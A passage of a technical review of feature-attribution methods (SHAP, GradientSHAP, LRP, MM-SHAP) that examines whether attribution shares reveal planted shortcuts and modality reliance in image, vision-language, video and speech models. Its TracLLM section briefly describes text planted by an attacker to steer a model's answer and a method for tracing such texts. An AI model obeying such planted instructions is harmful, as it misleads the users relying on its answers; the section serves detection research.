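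The bigger problem is assuming that the classifier uses the object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out that this assumption may be false for photographs. Classifiers sometimes miss a cow on a beach, or report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. An accurate heatmap of a classifier that relies on grass would score badly. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' network labelled a photograph of a bicycle "person", probably because most of the training images of bicycles also showed people. They also found that Score-CAM could locate objects well even when the classifier itself performed poorly, so a high share on the object doesn't show that the classifier performs well.

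Arras and colleagues use 10,000 computer-generated scenes instead of photographs. The scenes show simple objects on a plain grey surface, and the model answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background contains no information about the answer, so a model that answers well has to use the objects. Different questions about the same scene have different targets, so a method that always highlighted the most conspicuous object would fail on many of them. Their main score, relevance mass accuracy, is again the heatmap's sum over the target divided by its sum over the whole image.

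The known answer is less certain for questions that compare or count objects, because the relevant objects can be defined in several ways. Arras and colleagues use three definitions. They also try ten ways of combining the colour channels and report the best result for each explanation method. An analyst with an ordinary classifier has no known answers to check against, so couldn't tell which combination is best. The study concentrates on deterministic methods and does not include SHAP.

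Arras and colleagues also propose relevance rank accuracy, which is much less sensitive to noise. If the target has 200 pixels, this score is the fraction of the 200 highest-valued pixels that lie on it. In the earlier noise example, a target of that size had a measured share of only 11%, but its rank accuracy would still be about 95%.

### Forcing a classifier to use the cue

Planting a cue that matches the label does not guarantee that the classifier uses it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, and Adebayo and co-authors built earlier benchmarks that assumed the experimenters knew which part of the image mattered. Zhou, Booth and colleagues, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked one of these, a set of dog and bird images whose backgrounds matched the label perfectly. A classifier trained on it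 could do well using either the background or the animal alone, so attribution on the animal was not necessarily a mistake.

To remove this ambiguity, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of pairs of bird species and gave each image a random label, so that nothing in the original photograph could predict it. They then altered only the images with the positive label, using a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise, or a watermark reading "IMG" and four digits. A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, and its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images is less than one in $10^{43}$. Any classifier with such a high accuracy must therefore rely on the alteration, and the altered region should receive close to 100% of the attribution.

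The region has to include every place where the cue could have appeared. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A classifier can recognise a negative image by the lack of a watermark at the top, so attribution to the top is correct even though the image shows nothing unusual there.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, of which 70% had a test accuracy above 95%. None of the five explanation methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution on the altered region. SHAP came closest, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. This is an enrichment ratio of 1.7, but the other 31% of the attribution fell in places that could not have helped the classifier. Some of this may be estimation error, because the study used GradientSHAP on individual pixels and did not separately check the noise floor. The methods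 also often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent.

The share SHAP assigned to watermarks rose as the network became more accurate during training, as it should. With the other alterations and methods, the trend was weak or noisy. The share also rose with the watermark's font size, which is harder to justify. If a network relies entirely on the watermark whatever its size, the share should always be close to 100%.

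In another test, Zhou and colleagues kept a fraction $r$ of the original labels and flipped the rest, so that the bird itself could also help. They then calculated how much of the network's accuracy the cue should get credit for. Treat the cue and the original photograph as two players, with accuracy as the output. For a perfect classifier, the cue alone gives an accuracy of 1, neither player gives 0.5, and the photograph alone gives some accuracy $a_O$ of at most $r$. The cue's normalised Shapley value is

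$$\frac{\tfrac12\left[(1-0.5)+(1-a_O)\right]}{1-0.5}=1.5-a_O\ \ge\ 1.5-r$$

If the experimenter keeps 80% of the labels, the cue should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's share on watermarks fell as $r$ rose, but its share on the other alterations did not show this trend. Zhou and colleagues are concerned by this inconsistency with the Shapley axioms. However, the formula gives a grouped Shapley value for accuracy, while the measured share sums the absolute SHAP values of pixels for a network's output. Even exact SHAP values could therefore give a share outside the predicted range, which makes this test less decisive than the one with random labels.

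Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to text. They changed every article in beer reviews to "the" or "a", depending on a random label. Their model reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles, but the articles received just 8.6% of the attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis, in which developers train a model that has to use a known feature and check that the explanation method finds it.

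Every network in the random-label experiment relied on the watermark, so a method that highlighted any watermark, whether or not the network used it, would have looked successful. The experiment lacked a control network that had no reason to use the watermark.

### Clark and colleagues' three kinds of training

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added that control. They started from a well-known result by Lapuschkin and co-authors, who used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain a classifier of horses and cars. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network. The heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and many people took this as proof that such heatmaps show what a model has learned.

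Clark and colleagues collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made three datasets from them. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced set, half of the images in each class had it. The remaining set had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three kinds of image. The table gives the average AUC:

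| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks used the watermark. Their AUC was the highest in the table when the watermark predicted the class, but fell to 0.79 when it did not. The balanced networks did equally well on all three tests, so they had not learned to treat the watermark as a sign of either animal.

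Next, Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed pixel attributions for both. They divided the mean absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the mean over the whole image, which gives the enrichment ratio. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so the ratios convert directly into shares. For GradientSHAP, averaged over cats and dogs:

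| Training images | Ratio with watermark | Ratio without | Share with watermark | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.83 | 1.11 | 22% | 13% |
| Balanced | 1.67 | 1.04 | 20% | 13% |
| No watermarks | 2.32 | 1.18 | 28% | 14% |

The ratio is about 2 when the watermark is visible and about 1 when it is not, regardless of what the network learned. An analyst who saw 22% of the attribution on 12% of the image might correctly suspect a shortcut in the confounded network. But by the same reasoning, the analyst would also suspect the balanced network, and would most strongly suspect the network that had never seen a watermark in training.

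Whether the test image has a watermark explains 63% of the variation in GradientSHAP's ratio across all three kinds of training. The difference between confounded and balanced training explains 2%. The pattern was the same for the study's four other methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, and in a version of the experiment that varied the watermark's position.

The difference behind the 2% is small but not random. The ratio was consistently higher for the confounded networks, and with 1,440 test images the difference is statistically clear. However, it is only about two percentage points of share, while a network's unfamiliarity with the watermark raises the share by six to eight points. An analyst comparing two networks could easily mistake unfamiliarity for reliance on a shortcut.

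### Suppressor variables

Suppression may explain a high share when the model has not learned a shortcut. A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the label but helps a model remove unwanted variation from another feature. Suppose one pixel shows the animal plus the brightness of a watermark, $x_1=z+w$, and another shows only the watermark, $x_2=w$. The class depends on $z$, so the best model computes $x_1-x_2$. With $z=1$ and $w=3$, the output is 1. If the stand-in value for each pixel is zero, the SHAP values are 4 for the first pixel and −3 for the second. The second pixel has a share of 43%, although it can't be used to predict the class by itself.

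That share misleads only an analyst who takes it as a sign that the watermark predicts the class. The model does rely on the second pixel. Setting it to zero would change the output from 1 to 4, and removing it from the model would make the predictions worse. Clark and colleagues therefore warn against "correcting" a network because its heatmap highlights such a feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that explanation methods themselves need scrutiny before anyone can use them for quality control.

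Suppression could contribute to the balanced network's 20%, but it cannot be the main cause of the overall pattern, because a network trained without watermarks could not have learned to subtract them, and its share is higher.

### Brightness, edges and the black reference

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution mostly follows salience, meaning that bright or sharply contrasting parts of an image get high values regardless of what the model has learned. They support this with two heatmaps made without a model. An edge-detection filter gives the watermark a ratio of 1.6 to 1.8, and the image's raw brightness values give 1.4. *XAI-TRIS*, an earlier benchmark from the same research group (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024), found that popular explanation methods often failed to beat edge detectors or random baselines.

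To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 stood for the lightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The pictures and their edges were unchanged, and the newly trained networks had almost the same AUCs as before. But GradientSHAP now gave the watermarked area a lower ratio with the watermark than without it, under all three kinds of training. The result also reversed for one version of LRP, while another version and the deconvolution method still gave the watermark more attribution.

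The reversal occurs for GradientSHAP because its values scale with each pixel's difference from the reference image, which was zero everywhere in this study. Zero means black under the usual encoding but white under the inverted one, so a white watermark barely differs from the reference after inversion. For example, a pale pixel might have a value of 0.9 under the usual encoding and 0.1 under the inverted one. With a gradient of the same size, its attribution would be nine times smaller after inversion.

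"Salience" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what drives GradientSHAP in this study. The watermark looks equally conspicuous to a person under either encoding, but its numerical distance from the reference changes. The same problem leaves black tyres with no attribution when the reference is black. An analyst could check for it without retraining the model by computing the share with a black reference and then a white one. If the share changes a lot, brightness is probably responsible for much of it.

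The all-zero reference also makes one of the study's predictions an unfair test of GradientSHAP. Clark and colleagues reasoned that if attribution followed information, the watermark's area should have a high ratio even in images without the watermark, since its absence suggests a cat. But the reference has no watermark either, so the calculation never compares an image without the watermark to one with it. References drawn from the dataset would allow that comparison. Zhou and colleagues used such references, and their shares still depended on the watermark's font size, so changing the reference may not fully solve the problem.

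A second study by Clark and colleagues altered the lightness of whole images. From 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, they made a confounded set in which half of the animals were darkened and half of the vehicles were lightened. Networks trained on this set again relied on the cue, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images. GradientSHAP attributed more to the lightness channel in lightened images and less in darkened ones, however the networks had been trained. Zero lightness is black, so distance from the reference could explain this result too.

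### Does the network respond to the watermark anyway?

Clark and colleagues test whether attribution reveals that a feature is informative about the class. A share could fail this test and still describe the network correctly, because a network can respond to something that carries no information. Their AUC table suggests this happened. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced test images and to 0.85 on confounded ones, where most of the watermarks were on dogs. The watermark seems to have pushed these networks' outputs towards "cat", since a push towards "dog" would have made the confounded images easier than the balanced ones, but the results varied considerably between networks. A high attribution on an unfamiliar watermark may therefore be partly faithful.

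The balanced network's share is harder to defend this way, since its AUC is the same with and without watermarks. Individual watermark pixels could still affect its output in opposite directions and mostly cancel out, which would give the area a large attribution mass but little overall effect. The study could have settled this by reporting how much each network's output changed between the two copies of an image, but it reports only AUCs and attributions. If the output changed much more in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, the nearly equal shares would fail even to measure how much a single prediction relies on the watermark.

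The findings may not apply to SHAP values computed by masking patches. Masking a whole patch cancels opposite pixel effects within it, so this method could remove much of the attribution from a watermark that has no overall effect. But replacing a pale patch with black alters the image more than replacing a dark one, so some dependence on brightness would probably remain. Replacing the patch with a blurred version would reduce the contrast but might leave part of the watermark visible.

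Clark and colleagues also tested only one fairly small network architecture per study, with the default settings of each explanation method. They did not measure the attribution on the cats and dogs themselves, which may have been higher than on the watermark. Because their confounded watermark did not perfectly predict the label, the animals remained useful for classification, and the exact share the watermark should have had is unknown. The random-label design of Zhou and colleagues gives a precise target of 100% but has no balanced control. An experiment with both random labels and a balanced control would be better than either design.

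### Newer tests with planted shortcuts

Some newer designs vary the strength of the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes an experiment that adds a block of solid colour, different for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of ten percentage points, and trains a separate classifier at each step. As classifiers rely more on the block, their accuracy on clean images and the attribution to the images' real contents should both fall. This tests whether attribution changes with the degree of reliance, not only whether a cue receives attribution.

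Testing a model on images without the cue is another way to rule out salience. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier of cars and cats that learned to associate a small white square in the corner with cars. On test images without the square, the highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient heatmap. Since there was no bright square to attract attribution, a much better explanation than salience is that the network learned to rely on that corner. The example does not use SHAP, and the square was in every training image of a car, making it a far stronger cue than Clark and colleagues' watermark.

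Other researchers look for shortcuts by summarising heatmaps over many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) does this for meaningful segments and reports finding planted shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models. If the models are given the same images, brightness and edges are less likely to explain a difference, because they are the same for every model. But Clark and colleagues' networks were also given the same images, and the one that had never learned the shortcut had the largest share. A comparison between models therefore needs to include one trained on images where the cue appears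 equally often in every class.

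## Image and text shares measured in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text together and produces one output, such as the probability that a caption matches a photograph. It may answer from the text alone, for example by replying "two" to any question that begins "How many" because "two" was the most common answer in its training data. MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank first posted in December 2022, tests for this by computing attribution shares for the largest possible regions, all the image patches and all the text tokens.

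### How MM-SHAP splits the credit

Parcalabescu and Frank treat patches and tokens as players in a single game. A sampled subset can contain some of the words and some of the patches, so a patch gets credit for what it adds when the model receives only part of the caption. They black out patches in the image before the model extracts any features. Deleting an area's features after extraction could leave information about that area in the features of neighbouring areas.

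The sample of $2n+1$ subsets for $n$ units is just enough to add the units in one random order and then in reverse, which gives two measured changes per unit. The text and image attribution shares then add up to 100%.

The image is split into more, smaller patches when the text is longer, so that neither image nor text gets a larger share just by having more units. Most image-caption pairs have 16 patches. If the patches form a square grid, their number can only roughly match the number of text tokens. If each of 16 patches and every token contributed equally, the text's share would be 50% for a caption of 16 tokens but 38% for a caption of ten.

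### Scores for CLIP, LXMERT and ALBEF

Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models from three families that date from 2019 to 2021, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Their main test was VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each image with a correct caption and a "foil", which is the same caption made wrong by changing one phrase, such as a count, an action or a spatial relation. They also used MSCOCO photographs with either the right caption or a random one.

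| Model | Text share, VALSE captions | MSCOCO, right caption | MSCOCO, random caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| LXMERT | 41.9% | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| ALBEF, tuned for retrieval (MSCOCO) | 60.9% | 63.4% | 54.3% |
| ALBEF, tuned for retrieval (Flickr30k) | 60.6% | 61.1% | 56.6% |
| ALBEF, tuned to locate objects | 56.0% | 56.6% | 58.9% |
| ALBEF, tuned for question answering | 62.4% | 64.1% | 62.8% |

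They describe CLIP as balanced, LXMERT as visual and ALBEF as textual, and conclude that models do not all neglect the same modality. Individual samples varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. LXMERT's label also depends on the input. When the photograph is paired with a random caption, LXMERT's text share rises by 27 points, to the same level as the most textual version of ALBEF on those captions.

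Image and text shares on VALSE hardly changed when accuracy did. When the counting test switched to numbers chosen so that a bias towards small numbers would give the wrong answer, LXMERT's accuracy at ranking the right caption above the foil fell from 69% to 43%, while its text share went from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as a strength, because the score is supposed to measure how the model uses its input, whether or not its answer is right. But a score that mostly reflected the number of units would be just as stable.

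The version of ALBEF tuned for question answering rejected every VALSE caption, right or wrong, but still had a text share of 62%. Its match probability may have varied below the threshold for acceptance. The share doesn't show the size of that variation, but reporting the total attribution mass would.

### The dispute over accuracy

Earlier studies measured a modality's importance by the accuracy a model loses without it. For the image, this is

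$$V=\text{Acc}(\text{image, text})-\text{Acc}(\text{text only})$$

Parcalabescu and Frank object that $V$ can be zero even when the model used the image. If a model misreads a photograph and answers wrongly, and also answers wrongly without the photograph, both accuracies are 0 and so is $V$. $V$ can also be zero when both answers are correct. In caption matching, a good model given a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat answers "no match", and it will probably give the same answer if the photograph is deleted.

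Both objections are correct, but they count against accuracy rather than against removing a modality. If deleting the photograph raises the probability of a match from 2% to 30%, the model clearly used it, even though the answer stays the same. An analyst can therefore choose the output and the units separately. *SHAPE* (2022) treats whole modalities as players and uses accuracy as the output. *Towards Balanced Active Learning for Multimodal Classification* (2023) also uses whole modalities, but replaces accuracy with the probability of the predicted class, which requires no labels. With image $I$ and text $T$, the image's value is

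$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\bigl[v(I,T)-v(T)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The numbers of patches and words do not appear in this formula, but it is of little use for caption matching. If the output stays at its baseline unless both the image and the text are visible, symmetry gives each of them 50%, regardless of how the model uses them.

The accuracy-based studies had also contradicted each other. Gat and co-authors (2021) swapped images or texts for random ones and found that text mattered more in every model they tested. Frank and co-authors (2021) removed parts of the input and found that the image mattered more. LXMERT was the only model in both studies. Parcalabescu and Frank agree with the second study because LXMERT's text share is 41.9%, less than half.

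However, that figure comes from caption matching on VALSE. Their own text share for LXMERT is 51.5% on VQA, a set of questions about photographs, and 57.8% on GQA, a similar set. They quote scores from Gat and co-authors of 41.6 for text and 32.5 for the image, or a text share of 56%. The methods are therefore only about five points apart on VQA, and much of the dispute seems to come from comparing different tasks.

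### What a finer or coarser grid would change

Parcalabescu and Frank expected each modality's share to average 50% in caption matching because both should contribute equally. They also expected CLIP to be balanced because it encodes the image and text separately. But when the image and text have equal numbers of units, giving every unit the same attribution would also produce a 50% share and look balanced.

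Estimation noise also pulls shares toward 50%, and it could be large because each unit has only two measured changes. If half of the total mass were noise spread evenly over image and text, LXMERT's text share of 41.9% would correspond to a true share of about 34%, and the highest ALBEF share of 62.4% to about 75%, while CLIP would stay near 51%. Such noise would make the models look more alike than they are, but it wouldn't change their order.

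Varying the grid on the same image-caption pairs would show how much the measured shares depend on matching the number of patches to the number of text tokens. For a caption of 12 tokens, giving every token and patch equal attribution produces a text share of 57% with nine patches, 43% with 16 and 25% with 36. A measured share that followed these figures would provide little information about the model, while one that stayed at 42% with every grid would show that the matching hardly matters.

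A change in the share would not always be due to noise, because the Shapley values themselves can depend on the grid. Suppose the match score rises from 0 to 1 when the word "dog" is visible together with enough of the dog. The text share then depends on the number of patches that show the dog and on how many of them the model needs:

| Patches that show the dog | Text share if the model needs all of them | Text share if any one is enough |
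|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 16 | 6% | 94% |

If the model needs the word and all $m$ patches, they split the credit equally, so the word gets $1/(m+1)$. If the word and any one patch are enough, the word gets the credit in all orders of adding the inputs except those where it comes before every patch, so its share is $m/(m+1)$. The same model can therefore appear to rely mostly on the image or mostly on the text for the same photograph, depending on how many patches the analyst divides it into.

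Parcalabescu and Frank report shares for only one grid rule, but some of their results show that unit counts don't fully explain the shares. LXMERT's shares differed by 27 points between right and random captions, even though the photographs were the same and the captions came from the same collection. On the VALSE captions about whether something exists in the image, CLIP's text share was at its lowest (44.7%) and LXMERT's at its highest (51.7%). Caption length can't easily explain why the two models' shares shifted in opposite directions.

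### Video models with different numbers of frames

*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025), a study of video question answering, comes closest to testing the effect of unit counts. Pollard and Wray treat each frame, word, number and punctuation mark as one unit. They report the summed share for the video, the question and the multiple-choice answers. They also report a per-unit share, which averages the absolute values within each of these three parts before comparing them, so a share of 33% for each part means they are balanced.

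Their models take very different numbers of frames. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, the question and answers average about 133 words. That gives an approximate uniform share for the video:

| Model | Frames | Video's uniform share | Summed video share | Per-unit video share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 11% | 30% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 32% | 15% | 16% |
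| LongVA | 128 | 49% | 12% | 7% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 58% | 30% | 14% |

Pollard and Wray conclude that these models under-use video. LongVA is good evidence for this, since its video share is a quarter of what it would be if every unit had the same value. But VideoLLaMA2's 11% is exactly what its 16 frames would get in that case. The two measures also rank VideoLLaMA2 and VideoLLaMA3 in opposite orders. VideoLLaMA3's summed video share is almost three times VideoLLaMA2's, but its per-unit share for video is about half as large.

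The frame values may also be noisy. Pollard and Wray sampled 5,000 subsets, enough for only about 16 orderings of VideoLLaMA3's roughly 313 units. Nearly identical frames sometimes received very different values, and the ranking of frames by absolute value had almost no correlation with how Google's Gemini model ranked their usefulness for the question. Pollard and Wray think the models often focus on irrelevant frames, but estimation error would produce the same pattern. It would also inflate the video share, most of all for the models with the most frames.

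They also masked whole modalities. Without the video, LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 each lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on EgoSchema, although the summed video share was 15% for one model and 30% for the other. The test used only 50 questions, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the models.

In another experiment, Pollard and Wray added wrong answers to the multiple-choice options, and the per-unit shares of the video and question rose. Part of the rise could be arithmetic, since adding many easily dismissed words to the answers lowers the average value of an answer word. The masking results give mixed support for a real change in VideoLLaMA3. With ten extra answers, masking the video lowered its score by 40 points instead of 26 on EgoSchema, but by 15 instead of 20 on LVBench, a set of questions about hour-long videos.

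### Sound, lips and music

Speech recognition is a useful test because researchers can make one modality worse by a known amount. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) applied MM-SHAP to six models that transcribe speech from sound and a video of the speaker's lips. They matched the audio and video units in time. For example, Whisper-Flamingo receives 50 audio features per second but 25 video features, so they masked its audio features in pairs.

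On LRS3, a dataset of TED talks, most models had an audio share between 63% and 73% with clean sound. Under heavy background babble, the share fell to about 40% to 46%. Auto-AVSR, however, stayed near 57% throughout, which Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute to the fixed weights it uses to combine sound and video.

They interpret the remaining 40% or so as a persistent bias towards audio, which seems too strong. With equal numbers of units, 40% is less than audio would get if attribution were uniform, and masking a noisy audio feature may change the output even if the model weights the sound appropriately.

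The results on clean recordings make it harder still to treat an attribution share as a measure of how much a model depends on an input. Lip video received roughly a third of the attribution, but removing it left error rates close to those of the full systems. Removing the audio multiplied the errors of most models by ten to a hundred. Redundancy probably explains much of this, since lip movements help when SHAP's sampling has masked most of the sound but add little when all of it is present.

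*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) compared two models that answer questions about music. The more accurate model relied more on text. Even when the overall audio share was low, the models' attributions could pick out the key sound events, so Morais and Fuentes conclude that the models do not ignore the audio entirely.

### Models that generate text

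MM-SHAP was designed for models with one output, but a chatbot's answer has many tokens, and each one has its own set of SHAP values. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, had to combine them. They used a normalisation from CC-SHAP, their measure of whether a model relies on the same inputs when it answers a question and when it explains the answer. For input unit $j$ and generated token $t$, out of $T$ generated tokens, they compute

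$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad c_j=\frac1T\sum_t r_j^t$$

The first step puts all the generated tokens on the same scale, and the second averages over them. The text share is the sum of $|c_j|$ over text units divided by the sum over all units. CC-SHAP uses the signs of the $c_j$ because it compares the values for the answer with those for the explanation, and it gives 1 if the two patterns are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

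If the signs are kept until after averaging, positive and negative ratios can cancel and change the shares. Suppose an image patch has ratios of +0.4 and −0.4 for two generated tokens, and a word has +0.6 for both. The patch averages to zero, so the text share is 100%. Taking absolute values before averaging would give 60%. Cappellazzo and colleagues take absolute values first and then pool them over all generated tokens, which avoids the cancellation but gives more weight to tokens with larger values. Parcalabescu and Frank's averaging gives "the" as much weight as the word that answers the question, and they acknowledge that they cannot show their method is better than the alternatives.

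They tested four models with seven billion parameters each on 100 samples per dataset. These are the text shares on VQA:

| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

Noise can't explain shares this far from 50%, since the numbers of units were again roughly matched, usually with 36 patches. But the shares are not directly comparable with the 42% to 62% for the older models, because the text now includes the instructions. One prompt ends with "The correct answer is: (", which makes a letter the natural continuation. Masking those words can lower the probability of "A" even if the model chose "A" based on the image. Cappellazzo and colleagues leave prompt tokens out of their shares for speech.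 Doing the same here, or never masking the instructions, would show how much of the 85% to 97% comes from the question itself.

Parcalabescu and Frank also find that the image matters more for explanations than for answers, by up to 28 points on VQA. They rule out the greater length of explanations as the cause because the numbers of image patches and input tokens are matched. But length could still lower the text share through cancellation. If an input word raises the probability of some words in the explanation and lowers that of others, its average contribution shrinks as the explanation gets longer. Recomputing the shares with absolute values taken before averaging would settle whether this happens.

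According to the paper's body text, text shares rose on a rebalanced version of GQA, but in its table they fell slightly or stayed the same.

### From whole modalities to verbs and objects

A single share for the whole caption does not show which words mattered. *CV-Probes* (2024) uses MM-SHAP to measure the verb's share separately in 50 samples. It compares verbs whose meaning depends on the scene, such as "beg", with verbs that describe a visible posture, such as "sit".

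How a word is tokenised matters more for a region this small. In a caption of 12 tokens with 16 patches, a one-token verb has a uniform share of 3.6%, and a verb that the model's tokeniser splits in two has 7.1%. A rarer verb could therefore get a larger share just because it is split into more tokens. Comparing the average value per token, or masking the verb as one unit, would be safer.

Goldshmidt (2025) introduced PixelSHAP in *Attention, Please!* Pollard and Wray describe the method as grouping the pixels that belong to the same concept. It masks whole segmented objects, runs the model again, and scores each new answer by its similarity to the original. Each object gets a single value, so a large object's value isn't inflated by summing more terms. The method needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities.

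PixelSHAP divides up the drop in similarity between the model's original answer and its answer when the objects are hidden, rather than the model's confidence in an output. The result depends on the similarity measure, which might treat "two dogs" and "three dogs" as nearly the same answer and penalise a harmless rewording. The text also stays visible throughout, so the shares cover only the image's effect, and readers can't tell from them whether the model answered mainly from the question.

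Suppose an image contains a dog and a ball, and the answers have these similarities to the original:

| Objects visible | Model that uses the image | Model that answers from the question |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 | 0.980 |
| dog only | 0.70 | 0.990 |
| ball only | 0.50 | 0.985 |
| both | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Dog's share | 64% | 63% |

The dog's share is almost the same for both models, although hiding both objects lowers similarity by 0.70 in the first model and only 0.02 in the second. *MultiSHAP* (2025) examines interactions between modalities. An object's share or a modality's share cannot separate these interactions from what each part contributes alone.

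## Checking shares by removing the region or sentence

A removal test masks or replaces a region or sentence, leaves the rest of the input unchanged, and measures how the model's output changes. It takes only a few runs of the model, so an analyst can add it to any SHAP calculation. The result can differ from the attribution share even when the SHAP values are exact, and how they differ often suggests the reason.

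### Removing a region and keeping only the region

Suppose a classifier outputs a score for "vehicle", and the analyst uses a blurred image as the stand-in. Four runs test the vehicle's box in both directions:

| Visible part of the image | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 10 |
| Everything except the box | 2 |
| Only the box | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 |

Masking the box costs 8 of the 10 points, which measures how necessary the region is. Keeping only the box recovers 4 of the 10 points, which measures how sufficient it is. For a region $R$:

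$$\text{necessity}=\frac{v(N)-v(N\setminus R)}{v(N)-v(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{v(R)-v(\varnothing)}{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}$$

The classifier scores 10 on the full image, 4 on the vehicle alone and 2 on the background alone. The vehicle is therefore 80% necessary, because masking it removes 8 points, and 40% sufficient, because it scores 4 points by itself. The other 4 points appear only when both the vehicle and the background are visible. An analyst who only masked the vehicle would miss how much the classifier also depends on the background.

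The average of the two figures, 60%, is the vehicle's grouped Shapley value as a percentage of the total, with the whole background treated as one unit. The separate figures are more informative because they distinguish the three models described earlier, which all gave region A a 50% share. Region A is 0% necessary and 100% sufficient in the model where either region is enough, 100% necessary and 0% sufficient where both are needed, and 50% necessary and 50% sufficient where the effects add.

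*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows with text examples how keeping one passage at a time and removing one at a time can each fail. In the first example, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One sentence says that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither supports the answer alone, so keeping one sentence at a time can miss both. In the second, one text gives a television series' release date, and another, planted by an attacker, instructs the model to output the same date. Removing either one changes little, so the planted text looks harmless.

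TracLLM, a method for finding the passages behind a model's output, can use Shapley values of whole groups of passages, so it is related to SHAP. It discards the low-scoring groups and splits the rest until single passages remain. For each group, it averages only the largest changes in output, for example the top 20%, because some passages have an effect only when the passages they depend on are already present. This may help to find the right passages, but the scores no longer add up to the total change in output, so they cannot be read as shares of that change. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM found 89% of the malicious texts that one attack had planted in a question-answering dataset.

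### What disagreement with a share can mean

Comparing the share with both tests narrows down the explanation:

| Share | Loss when removed | Recovery when kept alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Large | The region carries most of the evidence |
| High | Small | Large | Another region has the same evidence |
| High | Large | Small | The region works only together with something else |
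| High | Small | Small | Effects inside the region cancel, or noise inflated the share |
| Low | Large | Small | The output needs many units at once, or the model reacts to the mask |
| Low | Small | Large | Many parts of the input repeat the same evidence |
| Low | Small | Small | The region has little effect |

For some rows, the analyst can mask the region's patches one at a time to tell cancellation from noise. Masking a patch changes the output if the patch has a real effect that other patches offset, but barely changes it if the patch's value is only noise.

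A high share and a large loss when the region is removed support the claim that this prediction relies on the region. They don't confirm the percentage, because the share averages the region's effect over many partial images and the removal test uses only one.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Few training photographs contain a large blurred or black rectangle, so a classifier's score may fall because of the rectangle rather than the missing vehicle. Conversely, the score may stay high if the analyst blacks out the vehicle along its outline, because the silhouette still shows a vehicle. Keeping only the region usually distorts the score more, because most of the image is then artificial.

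Masking other boxes of the same size gives a baseline. If masking the vehicle costs 8 points and masking an empty stretch of road costs 3, the mask itself may cause much of the loss. Repeating the test with a second stand-in is also easy. A more realistic replacement, such as an edited photograph with road in place of the vehicle, avoids the rectangle but may also change shadows or other details.

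SHAP has the same weakness, because it computes its values from many such partial inputs. If a share and a removal test use the same stand-in for the missing region or sentence, they may agree only because the model reacts to that stand-in both times. Agreement is more convincing when the removal test uses a different stand-in.

### Chest X-rays with a causal filter

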